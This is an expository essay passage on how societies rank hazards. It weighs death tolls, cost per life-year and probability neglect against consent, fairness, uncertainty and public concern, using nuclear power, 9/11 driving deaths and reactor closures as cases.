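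Nobody knows which hazard will kill them. Someone who only wants to stay alive should therefore want the government to spend money wherever it most reduces the chance of dying, whatever the cause. A person can reasonably dread radiation more than a fall down the stairs and still prefer a policy that prevents more deaths.

### Ranking hazards by lost life

In *Catalog of risks* (1979), the physicist Bernard Cohen and his colleague I. S. Lee tried to put all the main dangers of American life on one scale. They converted figures on accidents, diseases, jobs, habits and energy production into loss of life expectancy, the average time by which each one shortens a life. A 40-year-old at the time could expect to live another 34.8 years, so a 1 per cent risk of immediate death would shorten his life by an average of 0.01 × 34.8 = 0.348 years, or 127 days. For hazards that last a lifetime, the calculation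 adds up the losses at every age.

This measure gives more weight to deaths at 20 than to deaths at 80, so it departs slightly from the principle that a death is a death. But nuclear power comes near the bottom on either measure. Cohen updated the figures in 1991, and ACSH's *How To Rank Risks*, his summary for the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, includes these averages for the American population:

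| Cause | Average loss of life expectancy |
|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4.4 years |
| Cancer | 3.4 years |
| All accidents | 366 days |
| Homicide | 93 days |
| Radon in homes | 25 days |
| Pesticide residues in food | 12 days |
| Hazardous waste sites | 2.5 days |
| Hurricanes and tornadoes | 1.1 days |
| Dog bites | 0.12 days (about 3 hours) |
| Nuclear power, including accidents | 0.04 days (about 1 hour) |

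Cohen and Lee wrote that the order of their 1979 list should, to some approximation, be "society's order of priorities". They complained that some very large problems received little attention while radiation, near the bottom of the list, received a great deal. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) quote the passage as a typical example of how experts hoped to use such lists.

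Nuclear power ranks low even on its critics' estimates. The 1979 catalogue gave two figures for reactor accidents: 0.02 days, based on the 1975 reactor study, and 2 days, based on estimates by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry. Both are far below the 39 days for falls. Cohen's later claim that the public inflates the risk of nuclear power a thousandfold has weaker support. In his summary he cites no survey for it and refers instead to his bar chart, which enlarges the smallest risks a thousand times to make them visible.

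Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist, made similar comparisons in 1979 by listing activities that each added one in a million to a person's chance of death. They included smoking 1.4 cigarettes, drinking half a litre of wine, spending an hour in a coal mine, travelling 10 miles by bicycle and eating 40 tablespoons of peanut butter, which can contain a mould toxin that causes liver cancer. Living within 5 miles of a nuclear reactor for 50 years added the same amount through the risk of an accident. Wilson hoped the list would help the nation decide how to improve health and reduce accidents.

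Wilson's list equated a one-in-a-million risk with traveling 300 miles by car, which probably made driving look too safe. The reactor study put the yearly risk from cars at 1 in 4,000, or 250 in a million. At Wilson's rate, the average American would have to travel 75,000 miles a year to face that risk, several times the real distance. Correcting the entry would strengthen his case about reactors, but a large error is easy to miss in such a list.

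Slovic and colleagues objected that averages can also confuse people. A single takeoff or landing in an airliner reduces life expectancy by an average of 15 minutes, but almost all passengers lose nothing and a few lose decades. *Reactor Accident Risks in Perspective*, a conference paper, puts an American's average loss from reactor accidents at the same 15 minutes. As an alternative to averages, it considers ignoring any event expected less than once in 500 years, as engineers already do when designing many buildings and dams. Applied to each reactor separately, this rule would exclude meltdowns, even though the reactor study's estimates imply at least one every 500 years, on average, among 100 reactors. The paper favors averages, which avoid that problem.

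A more serious difficulty for Cohen and Lee is that a list of losses cannot by itself set priorities. Cohen's 1991 figures include 5 years lost by staying single and 9 years lost by living in poverty. Both come from comparing groups of people who also differ in other ways, so someone who married or escaped poverty might not gain all those years. The figures also don't show what it would cost to reduce each loss. A small risk may deserve attention before a large one if it is very cheap to remove.

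### What it costs to save a year of life

The argument from a limited budget therefore needs figures for the cost of saving lives. Tammy Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, collected estimates for 587 measures in the United States. They divided each measure's net cost by the years of life it would save. The median was $42,000 per year of life, but some measures saved more money than they cost and others cost over $10 billion per year of life.

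The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. In 1996, Tengs and the policy analyst John Graham examined 185 measures on which the country was spending about $21 billion a year to prevent some 57,000 deaths. They estimated that the same money, better allocated, could have prevented about 60,000 more.

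Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, disputed what these figures showed about actual regulation. Many of the most expensive environmental measures were proposals that had never taken effect, so the government could not have saved lives by redirecting money from them. Counting only years of life also leaves out nonfatal illnesses and damage to nature, which are among the main reasons for controlling pollution.

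The figures are also weak evidence that dread caused the differences, since Tengs and colleagues did not measure it. Air crashes kill many people at once, but the median measure from the Federal Aviation Administration cost only $23,000 per year of life, less than the median for road safety. The laws governing each agency may explain the differences as much as the public's fears do. The study does show that similar amounts of money can buy very different amounts of safety, so spending without comparing measures can buy less safety than the same money would elsewhere.

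### Probability neglect

Defenders of death counts also need to explain why the public would resist a policy that saves more lives. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is.

His clearest evidence came from an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001). They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome, and to state how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For some participants the outcome was losing $20, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The chance was 1 per cent for some people and 99 per cent for others. The typical answers were:

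| Outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The expected loss of money was 20 cents at a 1 per cent chance and $19.80 at 99 per cent. People overpaid to avoid the small chance of losing money, but their payment still rose 18-fold when the chance rose 99-fold. The same increase in the chance of a shock raised the payment by less than half.

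Sunstein found a similar pattern when he asked law students at Harvard and the University of Chicago what they would pay to eliminate a small cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. According to Reason's *Fear Factor*, students would pay four times as much to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after reading an emotional account of cancer. Among students who read that account, the median answer was the same for a risk ten times larger.

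These were small, hypothetical choices, and each person who considered the shock saw only one probability. A 1 per cent chance is hard to judge with nothing to compare it with. Sunstein reports that people respond weakly to small probabilities even when little emotion is involved. In one study, people offered to pay about the same insurance premiums for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. In another, they would pay only 20 per cent more for three times the reduction in the risk of serious injury. Fear seems to worsen people's existing difficulty with small probabilities.

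The same difficulty can lead people to do too little. Many divide the world into safe and unsafe, and ignore a risk if it seems small enough. When researchers told people that the chance of dying on a single car trip was 0.00000025, 90 per cent said they would not wear a seat belt. Wilson points out in *Regulating Environmental Hazards* that a car moving at 1 mile an hour can pin and kill somebody, so no speed above zero is absolutely safe. It is more useful to ask how much danger to accept in return for faster travel.

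If Sunstein is right, making a reactor ten times safer may do little to reduce the public's fear of it. The surveys of nuclear power cannot show whether he is right, because they did not measure how likely people thought a disaster was. But Sunstein also writes that people might do well to focus on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability to a disaster. The reviewers who found the reactor study's probabilities overconfident gave the public some reason to think that nuclear power was such a case, at least in the 1970s.

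### Breyer's insulated regulators

Sunstein concluded that institutions should limit policies based on ungrounded fears. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, had already proposed such an institution in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He described a circle in which the public's fears push Congress to pass rigid laws, agencies apply them using uncertain science and cautious assumptions, and the resulting rules reinforce those fears.

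One of his main complaints was that agencies spend huge sums removing the last small part of a risk. He had heard a case about a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire, where the parties had already cleaned up most of the site and were fighting over whether to spend another $9.3 million on it. The extra cleanup would have raised the number of days a year on which children could safely eat small amounts of the soil from 70 to 245, but the site was a swamp where no children played.

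Breyer also complained that agencies chose which risks to tackle almost at random and valued a life very differently from one rule to the next. He proposed a small central group of civil servants with experience in several agencies and in Congress. The group would compare risks across government and move resources where they would save more lives. It would need prestige, the authority to change priorities and enough independence to resist pressure after each new scare.

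Elected politicians would still write the laws, but the group would have considerable power over which dangers the government treated as urgent. Breyer thought the public might come to trust the group if it did its work well, but death tolls cannot confirm that political prediction. He could be right that spending was wasteful even if the public never accepted his solution.

### Road deaths after September 2001

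Terrorism provides the best-known evidence that people can die from avoiding a dreaded risk. Sunstein (2003) observed in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* that people often worry far more about terrorism than about statistically larger everyday dangers. After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying. Some drove instead, although driving is much more dangerous per mile.

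In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer tried to count the deaths caused by people driving instead of flying after the attacks. He compared American traffic in the last three months of 2001 with the same months in earlier years. People had driven more, particularly on rural interstate highways, and had more fatal crashes. He estimated about 350 extra deaths, more than all the passengers killed on the four planes. In 2006 he extended the comparison to a full year and raised the estimate to about 1,500.

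Some 42,000 people died on American roads each year, so even 1,500 deaths are less than 4 per cent of the total. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many deaths one would have expected without the attacks. The economist Garrick Blalock and colleagues (2009), in *Driving Fatalities after 9/11*, adjusted for other influences on road deaths, such as the weather, and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, nearly three times Gigerenzer's figure for the same period.

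Jenny Su and colleagues disputed the cause in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009). They found no nationwide increase in driving beyond the existing trend. In the Northeast, near the attacks, deaths had risen, and so had traffic offences involving alcohol and drugs. They suggested that stress was making people drive worse. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer responded in 2012 with figures for individual states. Driving had increased most near New York and in places with plenty of highways and cars, and deaths had tended to rise most where driving did.

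Both explanations may be partly true. Better information about the safety of flying could have helped people who drove to avoid planes, but it would have done much less for people who were already on the road and driving badly because of stress. The evidence fairly strongly suggests that fear after the attacks caused deaths on the roads, plausibly anywhere from a few hundred to more than a thousand.

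### Deaths from closing reactors

Closing nuclear plants can also cause deaths, because other power sources have to replace the electricity. Japan shut down its reactors after an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011. Imported fossil fuels replaced much of their output and raised electricity prices, by more than a third in some regions. People used less heating as a result, and Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effects in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019).

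They compared regions with larger and smaller price increases to estimate how much electricity use fell and how much more dangerous cold weather became. In the 21 largest cities, with 28 per cent of the population, they attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices, far more than the known deaths from radiation. The evacuation around Fukushima also killed more than a thousand people, many of them elderly, so the gap is smaller when the comparison includes the whole accident.

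In Germany, the main danger after Fukushima came from coal smoke. The government shut down roughly half of the country's nuclear capacity. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2019) used hourly data from power plants to estimate how each one would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, and they attributed about 1,100 deaths a year to the extra air pollution.

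They put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from those deaths. They converted deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will give up for small cuts in the chance of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Even the highest estimates they considered for the benefits of closure, from fewer accidents and less nuclear waste, were much smaller. The version published in 2022 lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year but reached the same conclusion.

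Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato (2019) got a larger number by asking how many deaths from air pollution Germany and Japan could have prevented if they had cut coal power instead of nuclear power. They estimated 28,000 between 2011 and 2017. This does not mean that closing the reactors caused 28,000 deaths, because the two countries would not necessarily have closed that many coal plants if they had kept their reactors.

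All these estimates depend on what would otherwise have happened. Germany had planned to phase out nuclear power since the early 2000s and had extended the reactors' lives only in 2010, so its decision after Fukushima partly restored an old policy. In Japan, the accident gave regulators new reasons to doubt that other plants could survive a tsunami, so some closures there were a response to evidence as well as dread.

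Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011) reports Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser's view that the United States overreacted to Three Mile Island, and adds that the coal plants built instead of reactors harmed many more people. But American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, so public fear probably explains only part of the choice of coal over reactors.

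The case against closing reactors is strong for Germany, even allowing for large errors in the estimates. Coal was already killing people every year, while deaths from a reactor accident were uncertain and, on nearly all technical estimates, much fewer on average. The Japanese estimate is less secure because it depends on two links, from prices to heating and from heating to deaths. Both cases support the claim that removing a dreaded risk can increase deaths.

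### Counting fear separately

Sunstein concedes that fear is itself a harm, even when the danger is tiny, because it is extremely unpleasant and can lead people to take wasteful precautions. Reassurance may not remove it, since some studies have found that discussing an unlikely danger makes people more worried, even when most of the discussion is trustworthy assurance that the danger is unlikely. Sunstein therefore accepts that a government may regulate a very small risk if the reduction in fear is worth the cost.

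On this view, an agency should state the benefit of reducing fear separately from the number of deaths prevented. Suppose cleaning up a waste site would prevent almost no cancers but would let 10,000 neighbours stop worrying. The agency could defend the clean-up as relief from worry and compare its cost with that of other ways to provide the same relief. It could not describe the site as a major cause of death or assume that the most frightening hazard also kills the most people.

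That relief is hard to value. If an agency asks the neighbours what they would pay to remove the risk, their answers may reflect the probability neglect that Sunstein wants to correct. Counting fear also gives campaigners and companies a reason to increase it, since more fear would justify more spending.

However, deaths caused by fear belong in the death count. A security measure that persuades people to fly when they would otherwise drive could save lives even if it never stops a terrorist. Security measures could also discourage people from flying. Blalock and colleagues found in a separate study that the baggage screening introduced after September 2001 reduced air travel by about 6 per cent, apparently because it made flying less convenient. Some of those travellers would have driven instead.

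## The case that a death toll leaves out what people rightly count

Sunstein would let a government count the public's fear, but only separately from deaths. Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff, two of the psychologists behind the surveys of perceived risk, have doubts about the death count too. They argue that every death toll depends on value judgments, and that people may have good reasons to rate a hazard as worse than its death toll implies. The people in danger may never have agreed to the risk, may be unable to control it, or may see the benefits go to others. The harm may fall on later generations, or the experts may know less than they claim. Philosophers such as Kristin Shrader-Frechette have defended a similar position, often called "rival rationality". On this view, the public and the experts apply different standards, and the experts' standard has no special claim to be the rational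 one.

### Deaths per what?

*Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events* (Slovic and Weber, 2002) lists nine ways to state the risk of death from a chemical plant. An analyst could give deaths per million people in the whole population, or per million people living within a certain distance of the plant. The deaths could also be divided by the number of plants, the tons of chemical produced, the value of the product, the tons of poison released, the tons people absorb, or the poison's concentration. Or the analyst could give the loss of life expectancy.

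All nine figures could be accurate and still lead to different conclusions. If a plant doubles its output and kills as many people as before, its deaths per ton fall by half, but its neighbours are in the same danger.

Something similar happened in coal mining. Fischhoff, in *Risk*, a guide he wrote for a committee of the National Research Council, cites a comparison that Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson published in 1982. Over about 30 years, accidental deaths per ton of coal had fallen a great deal, while accidental deaths per miner had risen slightly. The reason was that each miner now produced much more coal. These invented figures show how it works:

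| | Earlier | 30 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Miners | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Coal per year | 10 million tons | 15 million tons |
| Accidental deaths per year | 10 | 6 |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Deaths per 1,000 miners | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Deaths per ton equal deaths per miner divided by tons per miner. In the example, deaths per miner rise by a fifth, but output per miner triples, so deaths per ton fall by 60 per cent. Crouch and Wilson thought deaths per ton was the better measure for a nation that needs a certain amount of coal, but that deaths per miner might matter more to a union leader. We cannot tell from the accident records whether the nation or the union leader should choose the measure.

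Analysts also have to decide what to count as part of a technology. In 1979 Herbert Inhaber compared energy sources by the number of working days lost because of each, and much of the angry debate over such comparisons concerned back-up power. Wind turbines produce nothing on a calm day, so another source has to supply the power. If that source burns coal, an analyst can either attribute the resulting deaths to wind power or leave them out.

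Fischhoff suggests that an analyst could add a measure of spread to distinguish the road that kills 5 people every year from the dam that might drown 5,000 at once. One such measure is the standard deviation, which describes how far the yearly toll typically lies from its average. It is 0 for the road and √(0.001 × 0.999) × 5,000, or about 158, for the dam. Somebody still has to decide how much that difference should count against the dam.

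Slovic and Weber accept that the dangers themselves are real, but they go too far when they conclude from such choices that "there is no such thing as 'real risk' or 'objective risk'". Once people have agreed to count deaths per miner, an estimate of that rate can be right or wrong. In *Defining risk*, Fischhoff and Kadvany (2011) conclude more carefully that how people measure risk depends on what they value.

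The choice of unit also explains little of the disagreement over nuclear power. The reactor study's estimate of about two expected deaths a year is low per person, per reactor or per unit of electricity. Yet members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 hazards, while the experts ranked it 20th. If the League members had good reasons, most of those reasons must concern something other than how to count deaths.

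### Consent, fairness and control

A death toll counts a climber who falls from a mountain and a neighbour who dies in a chemical leak as one death each. Slovic and Weber point out that such a count leaves out whether people chose the danger and whether they benefited from it. Most people accept such distinctions elsewhere. For example, a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably save her life.

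An expected death toll also leaves out whether a risk is shared fairly. Suppose a power plant kills an average of one person a year. If the danger falls evenly on its 10 million customers, each has a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million. If it falls entirely on 10,000 neighbours who get no electricity from the plant, each has a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths are the same in both cases. Calculating the neighbours' individual risk would show how concentrated the danger is, but not that other people receive the benefit. In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), Shrader-Frechette argued that unequal burdens of this kind need a justification beyond a lower total number of deaths.

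Someone who wants to count deaths can accept much of this. A government could require consent, compensate the neighbours or forbid certain burdens, and still use expected deaths to measure the danger. The dispute is then partly about whether the word "risk" should cover unfairness too. But Fischhoff notes that the choice of definition can affect who wins a policy debate and which safety measures get money. If officials rank hazards by "risk" and risk means only deaths, they may never consider unfairness.

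Control is a less convincing reason. Drivers can reduce their danger by being careful, which people living near a reactor cannot do. But Slovic and colleagues noted in 1980 that most drivers believe they are better than average, so many probably overestimate how much their skill protects them.

Later generations can neither consent to a danger nor control it. An expected-death measure can include their deaths if the analyst extends the calculation far enough into the future, as someone assessing a nuclear waste store might. But the total would not show that the people who used the nuclear power had left the danger to others.

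The survey ratings only partly match these arguments about what ought to count. In 1978, people's risk ratings were hardly related to whether a hazard was voluntary. The ratings are therefore poor evidence that the public was already taking consent into account when judging risks, though a philosopher can still argue that a society should.

### When experts know less than they think

Even someone who cares only about deaths should take uncertainty into account, because an estimate of expected deaths is only as good as the analyst's list of what can go wrong. People are bad at noticing what such a list omits.

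Slovic and colleagues showed students a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. One group saw six main causes and a category for all other problems, and attributed 7.8 per cent of failures to that category. Another group saw a tree without three of the causes (faults in the starting system, faults in the ignition and mischief). These students should have attributed about 47 per cent of failures to other problems, because that category now had to include the missing causes, but they only doubled the first group's share. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did little better.

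Specialists can also be too sure of their numbers. In 1976 Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, but all seven ranges missed it. If the engineers' errors were independent, this would happen by bad luck less than 1 time in 100. The errors may not have been independent, since all seven were judging the same embankment, but a government would find a shared mistake even harder to detect.

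In other experiments, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98 per cent of the time, but the true value fell outside them in 20 to 50 per cent of cases. According to Slovic and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study used the same procedure to set its margins of error. The Lewis committee was certain that those margins were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an analysis gives a reactor a yearly meltdown chance of 1 in a million, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the analysis has missed something important and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then:

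0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005

That is about 1 in 20,000, or 50 times the analyst's estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. A member of the public who distrusts a very small probability may therefore be reasoning well, even if she cannot identify an error in the analysis.

Uncertainty can have the opposite effect in ordinary safety tests, making dangerous things look harmless. Suppose a chemical gives cancer to 1 in 100 animals that would otherwise stay healthy. A test on 50 animals has about a 60 per cent chance of finding no cancer at all (0.99 to the power of 50 is about 0.6). Fischhoff argues that people who test many chemicals on small samples therefore miss many dangers and raise few false alarms, in effect valuing chemicals more than people. The bias grows if regulators then wait for firm proof before acting.

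Better estimates of expected deaths could meet the objection as described so far, but Shrader-Frechette goes further. When the probabilities of a possible catastrophe are very uncertain, she recommends the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This would count heavily against reactors if the alternative were slightly dirtier air. The rule is much harder to apply when every option could end badly, as coal might through climate change. Following it also means ignoring even good evidence that one disaster is far less likely than another. Giving extra weight to uncertainty is much easier to justify than ignoring probability.

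### Concern as a cost

Like Sunstein, Fischhoff counts fear as a harm in itself. He notes that the worry is almost certain even if the feared accident never happens, and that stress can damage people's health and marriages. The total harm may be too large to tolerate, yet spread so thinly, in a few more divorces and slightly worse heart disease, that researchers can't detect it in any one place.

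If that is right, an analyst cannot conclude that concern does no harm just because nobody has measured its effects. But this also makes the argument hard to test, because a very small harm could go unmeasured too.

Fischhoff sees a further difficulty in deciding how much concern to count against a technology. One could use the concern people actually feel, or the concern they would feel if they knew the best available evidence. The concern people actually feel is the kind that does harm, but using it would penalise technologies that people fear without good reason and favour dangerous ones that have escaped attention.

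Informed concern need not match the number of deaths either. Fischhoff points out that people may reasonably worry most about a hazard they know is small, because it sets a precedent, because it will grow if unchecked, or because they have a good chance of doing something about it.

### An index of deaths, illness and concern

In 1984 Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope showed how an analyst could combine these different harms. They called defining risk a political act, because it expresses the definers' values about which consequences matter. Their index included deaths, illness and public concern, which they divided into dread and unknown risk, the two main factors from the surveys. They applied it to six energy technologies and found that the ranking depended on the definition used. Lathrop, in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, had already proposed a function that would include equity,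 the degree of control and the possibility of catastrophe.

An index of this kind takes three steps. The analyst chooses the kinds of harm to include, scores each technology on each one, and then multiplies the scores by weights that add up to 1:

risk = w₁(deaths) + w₂(illness) + w₃(dread) + w₄(unknown risk)

The next table applies the formula to coal and nuclear power. The scores and weights are invented for illustration, and each scale runs from 0 for no harm to 100 for the worst.

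| | Coal | Nuclear power | Weights stressing physical harm | Weights stressing concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 70 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Illness | 80 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Dread | 30 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Unknown risk | 20 | 70 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

When the weights stress physical harm, coal scores 35 + 24 + 3 + 2 = 64 and nuclear power scores 5 + 3 + 9 + 7 = 24. When they stress concern, coal scores 14 + 8 + 12 + 6 = 40 and nuclear power scores 2 + 1 + 36 + 21 = 60. Changing only the weights reverses the ranking.

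We can also calculate the weight on concern at which the ranking reverses. Let c be the total weight on concern, split equally between dread and unknown risk, with the remaining weight split equally between deaths and illness. Coal then scores 75 − 50c and nuclear power scores 10 + 70c. The two are equal when c is about 0.54, so with these scores, somebody who ranks nuclear power as riskier has to give concern more than half of the total weight. It is more useful to argue about whether concern deserves that much weight than about which technology is "really" riskier.

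The weights have meaning only in relation to the scales. If the analyst adds a third technology that causes three times the old maximum for both deaths and illness, and stretches those two scales to fit it, the physical harm scores for coal and nuclear power fall to a third of their old values. The ranking now reverses when concern has only 28 per cent of the weight. Anyone who keeps the old weights may therefore get a different ranking, even though their values haven't changed. The analyst should ask people how much they care about moving from the bottom to the top of each scale, and ask again whenever a scale changes.

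### Double counting, prejudice and hidden disagreement

One objection is that such an index may count the same deaths twice. People may dread nuclear power largely because they expect a disaster to kill thousands, and the index already counts those deaths separately. The risk of double counting is considerable because the dread factor in the surveys itself includes catastrophic potential and the chance that a mishap will be fatal.

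Suppose half of nuclear power's dread score in the example comes from deaths that the index already includes. Removing that half reduces the score from 90 to 45. If coal's scores stay the same, nuclear power ranks as riskier only when concern has more than about 67 per cent of the weight, up from 54 per cent.

An analyst could try to avoid the overlap by asking people to compare two hazards that cause the same number of deaths but different amounts of dread. This would work only if people accepted the stated death tolls. Someone who thinks the engineers have underestimated the chance of a meltdown may still express that belief through dread. The index would then combine the engineers' estimate of deaths with dread based on a higher estimate.

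Another objection is that weights can let prejudice into public policy. People may dread a disease more because they associate it with a group they dislike, or ignore a danger that mostly kills people they do not know. Counting concern would turn those attitudes into spending priorities. A defender of the index can correctly reply that a plain death toll also has weights, 1 for deaths and 0 for everything else, but that does not make every weight equally acceptable. Critics can at least challenge an explicit weight, and an agency could exclude reasons it could not defend in public.

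An index can also hide the disagreement it was supposed to settle. In the simplified version of the example, suppose half the population gives concern 20 per cent of the weight and the other half gives it 80 per cent. The first half scores coal at 65 and nuclear power at 24, while the second half scores coal at 35 and nuclear power at 66. If an agency averages the weights, it gets 50 for coal and 45 for nuclear power. It would then report that the two are about equally risky, although neither half of the population believes this.

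The obvious remedy is for the agency to publish results for several sets of weights. Readers could then see whether people disagree about the facts or about values, and whether the disagreement affects the ranking. But the agency would no longer have the single number that made an index attractive.

### What panels did with the evidence

Another way to choose weights is to have people study and discuss the hazards first. The Environmental Protection Agency conducted many ranking exercises in the late 1980s and early 1990s, mostly at the state level. Each group chose its own characteristics for describing the risks. According to *A Standard Multi-Attribute Representation of Policy Options*, this made the exercises more credible to participants but severely limited comparison between groups.

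Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, added that nobody had assessed whether most earlier rankings were valid or whether another group would reproduce them. They designed a standard method, which Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) tested in a companion study, *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*. The 218 participants, all professional risk managers rather than ordinary citizens, ranked the health and safety risks to students at a fictitious middle school.

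The participants ranked the risks in two ways. In the holistic procedure, they ordered the risks by considering each one as a whole. In the multiattribute procedure, the ranking came from the importance they gave to separate characteristics, much as in the index above. The two rankings agreed reasonably well for both individuals and groups.

That agreement partly addresses the worry that weights are arbitrary, because if people had chosen their weights carelessly, the calculated rankings should often have contradicted the direct ones. It is weaker evidence against double counting, since someone could count the same fear twice in both procedures. It also cannot show that the rankings were fair or correct.

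A later test with Chinese participants gave similar results. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* reports that the two procedures gave consistent rankings, that participants were satisfied with them, and that participants agreed with one another more during the exercise. The researchers had wondered whether greater deference to experts in China would affect the method's validity, but they found no substantial effect. The growing agreement is encouraging if participants were learning from one another, but group pressure could also have produced it.

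*Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the American Department of Homeland Security also adapted the deliberative method, using it to agree on which cross-border threats stood out in a list that included terrorism, illegal drugs, diseases and invasive species. These threats differ so much in kind and probability that a death toll alone would leave out much of what the department had to compare.

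Renn et al. argue in *Citizen Panels for Hazard Management* that involving the public from the start makes people more likely to accept a decision. They add that officials may resist because citizens who worry about their health may recommend expensive programmes.

An exercise in Vermont gives some idea of how ordinary citizens rank risks after studying the evidence. In an informal survey, residents worried most about contaminated drinking water and least about indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. But a committee of citizens that spent a year comparing the state's environmental problems ranked indoor air pollution and radon among the most serious and drinking water somewhere in the middle.

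The committee's ranking of radon was closer to the experts' than the surveyed residents' was, which suggests that residents ranked it low more because they lacked information than because they had a considered view about which deaths matter. The comparison is rough, since the committee members and the survey respondents were different people, but it is a reason not to treat every public ranking as a rival form of rationality until people have had a chance to learn about the hazards. Vermont's budget still matched the survey much more closely than it matched the committee's ranking.

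## The case that trust and politics matter more than dread

People may also reject a risk estimate because they distrust whoever produced it or oppose the project it supports. James Ramey wanted the reactor study partly for public relations, and somebody who knew this might have dismissed its figure of 1 in 5 billion without especially dreading radiation. On this third view, the dispute over nuclear power was largely about who should decide whether to build reactors and who would benefit from them. Asking people how dreadful or unfamiliar a hazard seems would then miss much of the reason for their opposition.

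Slovic accepts part of this case. In Science News' *Risky Business*, he calls defining risk "an exercise in power". Some of his critics go much further and argue that dread and unfamiliarity never explained people's judgments as well as the surveys suggested.

### How averaging improves the fit

In the 2013 repeat of the original questionnaire, dread and unfamiliarity explained 60 per cent of the differences in perceived risk among 30 hazards. Like nearly all the early studies, it analysed ratings averaged across respondents, which left out any disagreement between them.

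A small invented survey shows how much difference this can make. Three people rate three hazards from 1 to 7 for dread and for risk:

| Hazard | Ann (dread, risk) | Ben (dread, risk) | Cal (dread, risk) | Average (dread, risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 1, 4 | 2, 1 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Cars | 4, 2 | 5, 5 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Nuclear power | 7, 6 | 5, 6 | 6, 3 | 6, 5 |

In the averages, every 2 extra points of dread come with 1 extra point of risk, so dread explains 100 per cent of the variance in risk ratings. Across the nine individual pairs of ratings, the correlation is only 0.45, and dread explains 20 per cent. Cal gives her lowest risk rating to nuclear power, the hazard she dreads most. Among the three people's ratings of any single hazard, the correlation is exactly 0.

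Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, argued that the real surveys had the same weakness. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), he put the explained variance for individuals at about 20 per cent, "not 60 or more". *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, in Times Higher Education, gives a lower figure, perhaps 15 per cent, for the explained variance in how much risk people will tolerate or how much they want it reduced.

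Average ratings of a risk can conceal disagreement. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, asked 131 residents of Norwich, England, to rate 13 hazards on nine characteristics. Accidents in the home averaged 3.0 out of 5 for involuntariness, the midpoint of the scale, but 41 people had called the risk voluntary and 38 had called it involuntary.

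Some relationships also disappeared when the researchers compared different people's answers about one hazard at a time. The hazards that people on average considered unfair were usually the ones they considered unacceptable, with a correlation of 0.78, but individual answers showed this relationship for only 4 of the 13 hazards. Results like these led Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, to question whether characteristics such as dread belong to the hazards themselves, as the maps had seemed to imply.

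In Norwich, the nine characteristics together still explained between 14 and 50 per cent of the differences in individuals' risk ratings for every hazard except war, depending on the hazard and on how the survey defined risk. With nine predictors and 131 people, chance alone would explain about 7 per cent. Sjöberg's figure of 20 per cent is therefore plausible, but the characteristics sometimes explained more.

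Critics had also often stopped averaging and switched from comparing hazards to comparing people at the same time. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, separated the effects of these two changes. In the invented survey, giving up averages reduces the explained variance from 100 to 20 per cent, and looking at one hazard at a time reduces it to 0. Unless researchers separate the changes, they can't tell how much of the fall that critics reported came from giving up averages and how much from asking a different question.

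### What the early surveys did not ask

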